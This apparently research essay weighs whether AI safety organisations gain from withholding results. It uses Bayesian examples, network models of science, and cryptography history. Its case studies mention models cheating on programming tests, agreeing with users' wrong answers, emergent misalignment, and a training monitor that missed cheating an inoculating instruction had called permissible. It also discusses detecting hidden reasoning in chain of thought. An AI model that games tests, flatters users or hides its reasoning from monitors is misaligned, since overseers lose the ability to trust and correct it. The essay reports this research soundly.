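Secrecy does more damage when the second team gets a negative result. Outsiders who see only that failure will put the chance that the technique works at about 10 per cent, and most will probably abandon it. The company has seen one success and one failure, so it returns to its original estimate of 30 per cent. If it disclosed its success, outsiders would also estimate 30 per cent, and some of them might think a third test worthwhile.

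In *What is replication?* (2020), Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington argued that a study is a replication if any outcome would count as evidence about a claim from earlier research, whether or not the study copies the earlier procedure. Agreement would raise confidence in the claim, and disagreement would lower it. A second team's experiment may well provide such evidence about a withheld claim, but people outside the company don't know about the claim, so they can use the experiment as a replication only once the company discloses it.

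Withholding a result can give the public stronger evidence than publishing it immediately, but only if the company eventually discloses it. If the company published at the start and a second team then ran a check that simply echoed the first result half the time, everyone would be 72 per cent confident in the result. If the company instead stayed silent until an independent team had published, then revealed its own result, everyone would be 87 per cent confident, but the evidence would arrive later and the work would be done twice. If the company never revealed its result, outsiders would be only 63 per cent confident.

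The disclosure can also come too late to matter. In the early 1770s, Henry Cavendish showed that electric force weakens with the square of distance, by charging a hollow sphere and finding no charge on a globe inside it, but he didn't publish the result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb established the same law in 1785 with a balance that measured the twist of a fine wire. The two experiments shared few possible sources of error, so their agreement was excellent evidence for the law. But most physicists learned of that agreement only in 1879, when James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's papers, and by then the law was already accepted.

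A company that says it had already found a result must also persuade people that it did, and dated records would help. Even so, companies will be more inclined to speak up when an outside team's result matches their own than when the two conflict, so outsiders who hear only from companies that agree will be too confident in the result.

### Rediscoveries that nobody notices

People call something a rediscovery only if the second result matches the first. When a second team tries the same idea and gets a different answer, nobody thinks of the two projects as a pair, particularly if one of them is secret. A list of known rediscoveries therefore contains only agreements, no matter how often independent teams disagree.

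Suppose five teams test the technique independently. Two find that it works, and three find nothing and tell no one. Each success multiplies the odds that it works by four and each failure divides them by four, so the odds end at 3 to 28, or just under 10 per cent. Someone who has heard only about the two successes will put the chance at 87 per cent. Rediscoveries are strong evidence only for someone who knows roughly how many teams tried.

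### Teams that share their mistakes

Wimsatt warned that scientists can mistake repetition for robustness when their methods are less independent than they look. His main example was group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits that benefit a group at the expense of its members. Many mathematical models had suggested that group selection was too weak to matter. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed them and found that they shared simplifying assumptions that biased them towards this conclusion. Their agreement therefore reflected the assumptions at least as much as nature.

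Two AI safety teams can make the same mistakes because they often experiment on the same few models, run the same public tests and use the same commercial model to grade the answers. If the grader tends to overlook one kind of bad behaviour, both teams will report that they have eliminated it. Many researchers also pass through the same training programmes and read the same forum. A researcher may hear at a party that a company has given up on an approach, and later drop it without remembering why.

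Teams can think alike without any contact. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested began with ideas much like the human researchers' own, presumably because the agents had learned from much the same literature. As more teams delegate research to the same few AI models, those teams may increasingly make the same choices for the same reasons.

A clean test of the robustness argument in AI safety would need a finding that one organisation kept private, a second team that reached it without hints, and a later disclosure that let others compare the two results. Neither of the two most promising recent cases meets all three conditions, but both show how strongly agreement between teams can support a finding.

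### Two papers on inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two groups published the same technique, *inoculation prompting*, on the same day and under the same name. It addresses a common problem in *fine-tuning*, the further training of a model on chosen examples. If the examples contain bad behaviour alongside a useful skill, the model tends to learn both. With inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction before people use the model. Because the instruction already produces the behaviour during training, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit.

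Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They also tried the technique on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect on three datasets.

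In *Inoculation Prompting*, a paper with the same main title as that of Tan's group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used smaller models that anyone can download. They tried to stop the models from cheating on programming tests, relying on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers in maths, and writing abusive replies. The bad behaviour fell in all four settings. The models also largely kept the skills they were meant to learn, which Tan's group had not set out to measure. Wichers and colleagues suggested choosing instructions by how much bad behaviour they produce before training, because those that produce more usually work better.

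Neither group had withheld anything. According to a footnote in *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement, they learned about each other too late for a merger to make sense, but early enough to coordinate the name and the release. They were working in parallel, so any benefit or waste from the duplication can't be attributed to secrecy.

The groups were fairly independent, working at different organisations with different models and data. But Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks, one of the other paper's authors, for feedback and discussions. Both groups also knew that models trained to write insecure code for an explicitly educational purpose had not become broadly misaligned, a result close to the central idea. Tan co-wrote the paper that reported it. A third group reached a similar technique for reinforcement learning (training by reward) that autumn and called it "recontextualization".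 Wichers and at least two co-authors also belonged to this group, so it was not a separate discovery.

Two of Tan's co-authors, Riché and Warncke, later found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) that a shared feature of the experiments had made the technique look better than it was. They explained that a model trained with any fixed sentence in its instructions may learn to show its new behaviour mainly when that sentence is present. Both groups removed the inoculating instruction before testing, so some bad behaviour might have disappeared only because the instruction was missing, and good behaviour could fade for the same reason.

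Riché and Warncke re-created seven setups from the two papers to measure this. In some of them, irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that honey never spoils, produced much of the effect. When they replaced the single fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings, the models often recovered the good habits, but in most setups the bad ones came back too. They concluded that inoculation was real but that this other effect explained part of its apparent success. The size of that part varied greatly between setups.

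Riché and Warncke's evidence has gaps, since each data point came from a single training run and they had trouble reproducing two of Wichers's setups. The original groups had not ignored the danger, either. Wichers and colleagues had tried irrelevant instructions, such as one forbidding the programming language C#, and found that they worked much worse than inoculation. Even so, two groups with reasonable controls had agreed on a result that was right in direction but probably too large. Because both had tested the technique in the same way, the problem could not be found by comparing their results. Riché and Warncke found it by re-running published experiments, which they could not have done if either group had kept its methods private.

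*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which Tan also co-wrote, reports a more serious limitation. The inoculated models passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training examples. An innocent instruction could trigger the misbehaviour if its form was similar to the inoculating one, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but didn't disappear when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Tan and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2025, when the instruction "You write secure code" still brought out broad misbehaviour in a model they had inoculated.

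*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes another later test of one of the four settings that Wichers and colleagues used, a maths task in which users propose wrong answers. The rebuilt task was designed so that models could not succeed by a shortcut, and inoculated models rarely corrected the user properly. A model that stops agreeing with a mistake is less useful than one that also gives the right answer, and a test that measures only agreement would not distinguish the two.

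Disagreement between the two original groups was useful. In the discussion below *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Tan's group said the technique had worked much less well when the instruction described only half of the training examples. A member of the other group had found that all three instructions tried worked well on a mixture of honest and cheating programs, and suggested follow-up experiments to explain the difference. If one group had kept its result private, nobody would have known there was a conflict to investigate.

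Anthropic later adopted inoculation prompting, listing it in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview as a "backup mitigation" against bad habits that spread beyond the situation in which a model learned them. This isn't a third discovery, because two of the second paper's authors worked at Anthropic, and Wichers and colleagues did the research in the company's fellowship programme. The company may have used the idea before October 2025, but its later use isn't evidence that it did.

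Adoption also doesn't show how well the technique works, because Anthropic combined it with checks on its training tasks and monitoring of the training. The report does include one drawback that an outside group might not have found. In a trial, the monitoring system missed one kind of cheating because an inoculating instruction had described it as permissible. Anthropic says it removed some details from the same part of the report, including some about how it checks its training tasks, to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders who develop similar checks cannot tell whether they are repeating work that Anthropic left out.

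Alex Mallen, a co-author of the second paper, has pointed out an apparent conflict between its results and Anthropic's. Wichers and colleagues got the best results from instructions that described the exact misbehaviour, whereas Anthropic found that general instructions worked well in reinforcement learning. Mallen suspects that the results differ because the two groups used different kinds of training. If so, neither result is wrong, but either group would have drawn too broad a conclusion from its own experiments alone.

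### Filtering hazardous text from training data

In August 2025, two groups reported that they had reduced language models' knowledge of dangerous subjects by removing text from the data used in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One group, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), worked mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. For *Deep Ignorance*, they searched the data for terms linked to biological threats. In their strictest version, they discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the total. In another version, they used a small model to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

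Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the hazardous topics and did not hurt their performance on unrelated ones. The effect withstood as many as 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. That was more than ten times as long as the protection from existing methods had lasted. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question or let them search for it.

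Chen, Tucker and colleagues reported similar work at Anthropic on 19 August 2025 in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed it from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch. This reduced the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, without damaging their useful abilities.

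The two projects almost certainly began independently. Fortune (2025) had covered the first only five days before Anthropic published the second, which is too little time to design a filter, train new models and test them. The groups also used different data and covered different hazards. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that filtering can reduce dangerous knowledge without much loss of other abilities. But it doesn't support the most striking claim in *Deep Ignorance*, that filtered models resist later tampering, unless Anthropic tested that too.

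Two teams that reach the same result independently may still share a source of error. O'Brien and colleagues found that models can exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, picking the right option without the knowledge the question is meant to test, so they built harder versions of a standard biology test. Another team that used the standard version would still have had this flaw in its results.

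This case is closer than inoculation prompting to rediscovering something withheld, but the company is OpenAI. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI had disclosed that it filtered hazardous material from the training data of a model it had just released for download, and had hinted that it did the same for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. The company may therefore have had a working filter more than a year before either group published. If it also knew how well the filter worked, O'Brien and colleagues partly rediscovered a withheld result.

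OpenAI's remarks gave outsiders little confirmation. A company's use of a filter suggests that its staff think filtering is worthwhile, but it doesn't provide a measurement to compare with anyone else's. OpenAI could compare the new results with its own, and if they matched, only OpenAI could be more confident in both. Biderman also observed that such work is rare in public research because it takes so much time and money. For expensive questions, such as how filtering performs in much larger models, there may be no second team to confirm what a company has found.

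### Findings that only seem to match

Two findings can also sound alike but support different claims. Suppose a company privately concludes that most neurons, the small units that make up a network, each have a single job. An outside team later publishes a finding that a neuron rarely handles two unrelated concepts at once.

A neuron may respond to French poetry in one text and to tax law in another, but never to both at once. Such a neuron would fit the outside team's finding and count against the company's. If the company then announced that outsiders had confirmed its result, nobody else could tell that the two claims differed until the company published the details.

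### Whether repetition gets a finding noticed

A second discovery may also be useful because people ignored the first. The sociologist Robert Merton made this case in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) and *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of which involved just two discoverers, and he believed that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science. Scientists often overlook a finding or fail to see why it matters. Repetition that looks wasteful is a kind of insurance against this, because others are more likely to hear about a discovery and build on it if several people make it independently.

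Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866, and few biologists took notice. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns separately reported the same patterns, and within a few years Mendel's laws were central to the new science of genetics.

A second discovery is not always enough to get a theory noticed, though. Charles Darwin described his theory of natural selection in an 1844 essay that he did not publish. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the same theory, sent him a summary. Darwin's friends presented both men's work to the Linnean Society of London that July, and hardly anyone paid attention. The theory became famous only after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* the following year.

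Besides duplicating each other's work, the two inoculation-prompting groups agreed on one name and announced their papers together, so a reader who found one paper would easily find the other. The third group used a different name, which shows how easily a match can go unnoticed when groups don't coordinate.

Merton's argument does not support withholding, because a secret discovery cannot attract anyone's attention. If each published discovery has a 30 per cent chance of persuading others to use a technique, two independent publications have a 51 per cent chance between them (1 − 0.7²) and three have about 66 per cent. A company that keeps its discovery private removes one of those chances. When an outside team later finds and publishes the technique, the chance that other developers adopt it rises from zero to 30 per cent, which the company could have achieved at the start by publishing.

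## Whether working without the earlier result produces different ideas

A second team may also be useful because it finds a different way to think about the problem. People who have seen an answer usually adopt its concepts, along with any blind spots, so a team working without the earlier result is more likely to develop its own. According to this argument, withholding a result leaves the field with more approaches, some of which may be better than the original.

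Suppose the company that secretly detects hidden reasoning in its models trains a second model to spot suspicious passages in the first one's chain of thought. If the company publishes this method, the two outside researchers will probably spend their researcher-month adapting the detector. If it doesn't, they may try something else, such as deleting parts of the written reasoning to see whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on the deleted parts. This test could catch hidden reasoning even when the written text looks innocent, and the researchers might never have thought of it if they'd had a working detector.

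MIRI applied a version of this argument to its own staff. In the 2018 post announcing the nondisclosure policy, Soares observed that scientists in the early stages of a subject have often worked alone or far from their colleagues. He suggested that isolation makes it easier to develop "a new way to factor the phenomenon", whereas people with an audience keep translating their ideas into the language others already use. He also compared closed research to the "stealth mode" of some start-ups, which founders say helps them focus.

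This is a reason to avoid an audience during the work, and an organisation could do that and still publish afterwards. It isn't a reason to avoid other people's ideas. Soares thought that contact with the lively field of machine learning tended to spark new ideas, and MIRI's staff could still read whatever outsiders published. Outsiders, by contrast, have an audience but can't read MIRI's work. If contact sparks ideas for MIRI's staff, it presumably would for outsiders too.

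There is better evidence that people copy each other more than they need to. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants guessed numbers, received scores and could see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when a different one was equally good. Less copying would allow more variety, but people who don't copy also miss out on good solutions. Philosophers and social scientists have used mathematical models and further experiments to study when the added variety is worth that loss.

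### How sharing can mislead a group

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, provides the best-known formal support for limiting communication. In its model, scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new method. In every round, they use the method they think is better, then update their confidence by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of the two teams, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Only using the new method produces evidence about it, so if everyone gives up on it, the group never finds out whether that was a mistake.

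Zollman illustrated the danger with an example of four medical researchers. A new treatment is better than the old one, but they don't know this. Their initial confidence that it is better ranges from 33 to 66 per cent. The two who are above 50 per cent try it, while the other two stay with the old treatment. Each experiment has a 60 per cent chance of giving the right answer, but both researchers who try the new treatment get the wrong one. Each disappointing result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

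| Researcher | Initial confidence | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% (no experiment) |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% (no experiment) |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If the researchers share their results, all four fall below 50 per cent and abandon the better treatment for good. The chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D doesn't hear about C's failure, D remains above 50 per cent and runs another experiment, which may correct the mistake.

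The advantage of isolation is clearer after a second round. If all four share everything, the chance that they will all have abandoned the treatment by then is about 25 per cent. If nobody shares anything, the chance is about 6 per cent, because D would need two bad results in a row (16 per cent) and C would need a bad result in the first round (40 per cent). But without sharing, A and B would never learn that the new treatment is better, whatever C and D found.

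Zollman therefore looked for arrangements that do both. He simulated three kinds of group, running each simulation 10,000 times. In the fully connected group, everyone communicates with everyone. In the ring, each person hears only from two neighbours. The wheel is a ring plus one person who communicates with everyone. The ring settled on the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the fully connected group. The fully connected group was the fastest and the ring the slowest. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people, and those with fewer links were again generally more reliable.

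A run of unlucky results misleads fewer people in a sparse network because fewer people hear about it. When those using the new method got disappointing results, about four times as many people changed methods in a highly connected six-person group as in the most reliable one. But good results also spread more slowly, so a sparse network takes longer to reach the right answer.

The five most reliable six-person networks were all connected, though four of them would have split in two if any one link had been removed. Where accuracy matters more than speed, Zollman recommended limiting information "without making the network disconnected". His model supports slow or partial communication but not permanent secrecy, because an organisation that never discloses a result has cut the link from itself to everyone else.

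The model also mainly supports withholding discouraging results. If an inferior new method does well at first by chance, more people try it, and their experiments eventually reveal the mistake. Only a chance failure can make the group stop testing a new method. The model therefore doesn't justify a company's withholding a technique that works.

### How often the effect occurs

In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-ran his model with a wider range of assumptions and found that the advantage of sparse networks usually disappeared. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of the ring, a sparse network, fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5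 per cent.

Larger groups also benefit less from limited communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better method, while the fully connected group found it 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Few people would accept that delay to avoid an error that happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

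The effect is largest when there are few scientists, each collects little data per round, and the methods are hard to tell apart. Much AI safety research probably meets these conditions. Only a few small teams may be working on a given question, each tests its ideas on a handful of models, and noise can easily hide the difference between two techniques. Rosenstock and colleagues' objection may therefore be weaker here than in a large, well-funded science.

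They also objected that hiding data seems an odd response to having too little of it, even where the effect is strong. A group can share all its data and still avoid settling too early if some members stubbornly keep testing the unpopular method, or if everyone demands more evidence before dropping it. Zollman made a similar point in 2010 with a later version of his model, in which strong initial opinions had the same benefit as limited communication. An AI safety organisation that worries about everyone copying its approach could publish it and pay another team to pursue a rival one.

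Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that variety has little value when problems are easy, and that restricting communication to preserve it slows agreement. He adds that exploring is a public good, since the person who tries an unpromising method bears the burden while everyone else benefits from the findings. A group may therefore explore too little if left to itself. Secrecy is one possible remedy, but funders can also pay people to explore without hiding anything from them.

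Clear historical examples of harm from too much communication are also hard to find. The usual example is a 1954 study by a gastroenterologist named Palmer, which is said to have been so widely read that it turned researchers away from the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, probably because he used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Researchers paid little attention to the bacterial theory until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980, and they later won a Nobel Prize for proving it. But the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's study suggests that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory, in which case a smaller readership would have made little difference.

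### Experiments with groups of people

Zollman's scientists choose between two methods they already know. Researchers who rediscover a result have to come up with a method, which is more like searching a large space of possible solutions. Experiments in which people search such a space have produced conflicting results.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 experiments over the internet. In each, sixteen people searched for solutions to a complex problem and shared what they found. The groups in which information travelled quickly did better, even though the problem had features that ought to have favoured slower networks. Sharing also helped in general, as people who searched together did better on average than people who searched independently. (Zollman's survey lists this among the experiments in which limiting information can help, but its main result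 is the opposite.)

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) got a very different answer in an experiment with 180 data scientists, who had to decide which variables to include in a statistical model. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem for fifteen rounds. In one trial, they had 14 variables for predicting a large company's weekly sales, which gave 16,384 possible combinations. Participants in one group could see the best four solutions that anyone had found, while those in the other could see only the solutions of four neighbours.

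After the first round, the average solution was 69 per cent better in the well-connected groups than in the less connected groups, because their members had quickly copied the best one available. But by the end, the less connected groups had the better solution in all eight trials. Their best solutions were 20 per cent better on average, and in four trials they found the best one possible, which no well-connected group did. People in both kinds of group spent equally long exploring, but the members of the well-connected groups all explored near the same place.

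When exploring, participants in the experiment could add or remove only one variable at a time, and the software undid any change that made their model worse. This made it hard to reach a better model if the first step toward it worsened the results. A researcher with a promising method can accept worse results for a few months in the hope of finding something better. Brackbill and Centola acknowledge that they studied people under pressure to improve at every step. That pressure may be more typical of a company team with a product to release than of a doctoral student.

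The effect of sharing also depends on how people use the information. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that sparse networks did better when people copied whoever was most successful, while dense ones did better when people copied the most common solution. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, also modelled people asking colleagues with other skills what they would do next. The sparse network did better when the simulated people mostly copied each other, and the dense network did better when they mostly asked for advice. On difficult problems, the best solution in a fully connected group of copiers was even worse than the best one found by people working alone.

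The argument for ignorance therefore depends on what readers would do with the result. Publishing a safety result may reduce variety if most readers will just install it, but it should lead to new ideas if they will combine it with expertise the original team lacked. Even pure copying has an advantage. In Akçakır and colleagues' model, it raised the average member's performance, though it made the best solution worse. A mathematician who wants one proof cares only about the best solution, but the average also matters for a technique that prevents accidents, because a developer that uses a poor one can cause harm whatever the best developer has found.

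None of these experiments tested what happens when a good solution stays hidden permanently. In the less connected groups that did so well, solutions still spread from neighbour to neighbour until most people had them. Cryptography provides evidence about real secrets in two cases where both the original discovery and the rediscovery have become public.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key, for instance by sending it with a courier. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key that decrypts it.

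James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in 1970 that people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson described a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. O'Reilly lists their internal reports. The three men called the idea "non-secret encryption" and told nobody outside the intelligence world. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea and essentially the same method as Williamson's for agreeing on a key. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the method now called RSA, which was essentially Cocks's. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over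 prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel.

The methods are so similar that one example covers both. In RSA, the owner of the keys multiplies two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product, *n* = 33, and an exponent, *e* = 3. To send the number 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner recovers the 4 by raising 31 to a private exponent, 7, and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. Working out the private exponent requires the two primes, which are hard to recover from *n* if they are hundreds of digits long. Cocks's version used *n* itself as the public exponent, so it was a special case of RSA.

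The outsiders did find one important new use for such keys, digital signatures. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing them as well as public keys. A signature uses the keys in the opposite order. The owner raises the message to the private exponent, so that 4 becomes 16 (the remainder of 4⁷). Anyone can then raise 16 to the public exponent and get 4 back (the remainder of 16³). This shows that the message came from the owner, since nobody else could have produced the 16. People now use signatures to check that a website or a software update is genuine.

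Cocks's mathematics would have worked for signatures too, but GCHQ's job was to provide secure codes for the government and armed forces, and Ellis wanted to know whether they could do without shared keys. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces Ellis's inspiration to a wartime engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had suggested that the receiver of a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, while the receiver, who knew what it was, could subtract it. This approach leads naturally to better ways of keeping messages secret. Diffie and Hellman were also thinking about strangers doing business over computer networks, who would need an equivalent of a signed contract.

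The change from "non-secret encryption" to "public-key cryptography" was partly a change of name. For secret messages, the two descriptions are equivalent. Signatures did change the framing, because a key that had been a tool for hiding messages also became a way to prove who had written them.

Diffie and Hellman thought of digital signatures without having read Cocks's report, but this is weak evidence that ignorance of the report produced the idea. They thought of signatures because they had different problems to solve from GCHQ's, and reading the report wouldn't have changed those problems. They might have thought of signatures sooner if they had read it, since they would have started with a working method. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him that the outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had. They had also made it public, so thousands of people could work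 on it.

The history of RSA supports this explanation. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had read Diffie and Hellman's paper, which described what a public-key system should do but lacked a complete example, and they found one within about a year. At GCHQ, three years passed before Cocks, a newly recruited mathematician who knew number theory, heard about Ellis's idea and soon solved the problem. If Ellis had been able to publish, someone with the right training would probably have read his paper much sooner.

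GCHQ's secrecy delayed publication of the idea by up to six years and of a complete method by about four. The direct loss was probably modest, because computers were expensive and slow, and few people outside government had a network to protect. The work that GCHQ and the universities duplicated also took only a few people a few years. But the delay would have done much more harm if millions of people had already been sending payments over the internet.

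### Differential cryptanalysis

The other secret was a way to attack the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed in about 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles text in sixteen rounds. Each round combines part of the text with part of a secret key and passes the result through eight tables, known as S-boxes, which replace each group of six bits with four bits. IBM published the whole cipher but did not explain how it had chosen the tables, and many people suspected that it had planted a hidden weakness.

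In July 1990, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes from round to round. The key has no effect on the difference when it is first combined with the text. For example, if the key 0110 is combined with the messages 1011 and 1001, it flips the second and third bits of each, giving 1101 and 1111, which still differ only in the third bit. The attacker therefore knows what difference enters the S-boxes without knowing the key.

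The S-boxes then change the difference, but not completely at random. For one particular input difference, the first S-box can produce only eight of the sixteen possible output differences, and it produces one of those eight for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. The attacker can therefore predict the output difference correctly a quarter of the time. The attacker strings such predictions together and encrypts an enormous number of pairs to find some that followed the predicted path. The attacker can then use these pairs to work out parts of the key.

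*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that the IBM team, which had included Coppersmith, knew about this method by 1974. They called it the "T attack" and had designed the tables to resist it. One rule was that no input difference could lead to the same output difference for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so no single prediction could be right more than a quarter of the time. Other rules forced an attacker to make at least 1.6 such predictions per round on average, so the chance of getting them all right over sixteen rounds is at most about (1/4)^25.6, or one in 2.6 quadrillion.

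After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the design rules secret because they would have revealed the attack. The attack worked on many other ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

Coppersmith acknowledges that Biham and Shamir later improved the attack by letting the attacker skip the predictions for about four of the sixteen rounds. Calculated from his figures, the maximum chance of success rises about 7,000 times, to one in 360 billion. He doesn't say whether IBM had known about the improvement. Even with it, an attacker needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, so the attack on full DES was impractical.

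*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) applied the method to five other ciphers and two hash functions, which reduce a message of any length to a short fingerprint. It also showed that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. This was strong evidence that IBM had chosen the design carefully, and against the theory that DES contained a planted weakness.

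This case is evidence against the idea that working without the earlier result produces different ideas. Biham and Shamir worked some fifteen years later without IBM's notes, and they started from a different problem, since the Japanese cipher FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. Yet they arrived at the same method, the T attack, which they renamed "differential cryptanalysis" and gave a fuller account of what it could do. Coppersmith notes that Bert den Boer had used some of the same ideas against FEAL in 1988, and that Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before several of Biham and Shamir's papers. The structure of these ciphers seems to have led anyone who studied them closely enough to the same weakness.

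IBM mainly used the attack to design one strong cipher, while Biham and Shamir used it to test existing ones. When Coppersmith published IBM's design rules, designers could compare detailed accounts of the attack and the defence. Several of those rules were already known, because other researchers had worked them out by examining the cipher's tables.

The years of secrecy did clearer harm here than in the GCHQ case. Cipher designers in the 1980s did not know about a powerful attack that their ciphers would have to withstand. According to Biham and Shamir, they relied on rules of thumb with no theoretical justification. After den Boer broke the four-round version of FEAL, its designers doubled the number of rounds, but versions with up to 31 rounds turned out to be vulnerable. The company behind another cipher, REDOC-II, thought a single round was strong enough and offered $5,000 for the best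 theoretical attack on it.

Whether this was a loss depends on whose security one cares about. The NSA wanted to keep its advantage over other countries, and did so as long as foreign designers made weak ciphers. Anyone who trusted those ciphers was vulnerable. People who used DES were protected, because IBM had built in the defence without explaining it. An AI company could do something similar by releasing a model that resists an attack while keeping the attack secret. Developers who build their own models would then be as exposed as the designers of FEAL were.

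Publication also seems to have led to more new ideas than secrecy did. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, who had also been studying FEAL, described linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that needed fewer messages to break DES. IBM had made sure that no output of an S-box was too close to a simple sum of its inputs, but the S-boxes resist Matsui's attack less well than they resist differential cryptanalysis, so the designers probably hadn't foreseen it. Public researchers took sixteen years to catch up with IBM on differential cryptanalysis, but within another three they had apparently gone further than IBM had in 1974.

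### When a secret stops preserving variety

Both cases suggest that how long a result is withheld matters more than whether it is withheld. An organisation that withholds a result for a few months may give outsiders time to develop their own approach before they see someone else's. If it then publishes, everyone can compare the approaches and combine the best parts. Similarly, groups in Akçakır and colleagues' model did well if they exchanged advice first and copied each other later.

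Once outsiders have published their own version of a withheld result, keeping the earlier one secret can't make theirs any more original. IBM's team responded reasonably well to this. According to Biham and Shamir, the team broke its silence because others had rediscovered and published the attack, although Coppersmith would not say whether it was the strongest one they knew. GCHQ waited about twenty years after the publication of RSA, and by then cryptographers had little to learn from its reports except who had been first. Schneier notes that Ellis died a few days before GCHQ released his account, so he never received public credit.

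An organisation that cites variety of ideas as a reason for secrecy should therefore be willing to set a disclosure date, and to disclose earlier if someone else publishes. MIRI's policy has no such date. The wish for fresh ideas can't justify that, but MIRI's fear of speeding up AI may, since the danger doesn't necessarily end when an outsider finds part of the answer.

Readers can also easily overestimate how much variety a rediscovery has added, because two groups that have never met will nearly always use different words, even for the same idea. A better test than wording is whether the outsiders can do something with their version that the original discoverers couldn't do, or hadn't thought of doing, with theirs. Digital signatures meet this test, and the improvement that saved an attacker four rounds may too. The phrase "differential cryptanalysis" does not, because a new name alone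 gives the field no new approach.

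## Whether rediscovery trains researchers

Rediscovering a result may make people better at research even if it adds no evidence or new ideas. If the company in the earlier example had published its method for detecting hidden reasoning, the two outside researchers could have had it working much sooner, but they might have understood it less well and been less prepared for the next problem.

The argument has three premises. People who work out a result gain skills that they wouldn't gain by reading about it. The field is short of people with those skills. And the researchers could not have gained them as efficiently in some other way. If all three are true, the training makes up for some of the duplicated work. The third premise is the weakest, and it is easy to overlook.

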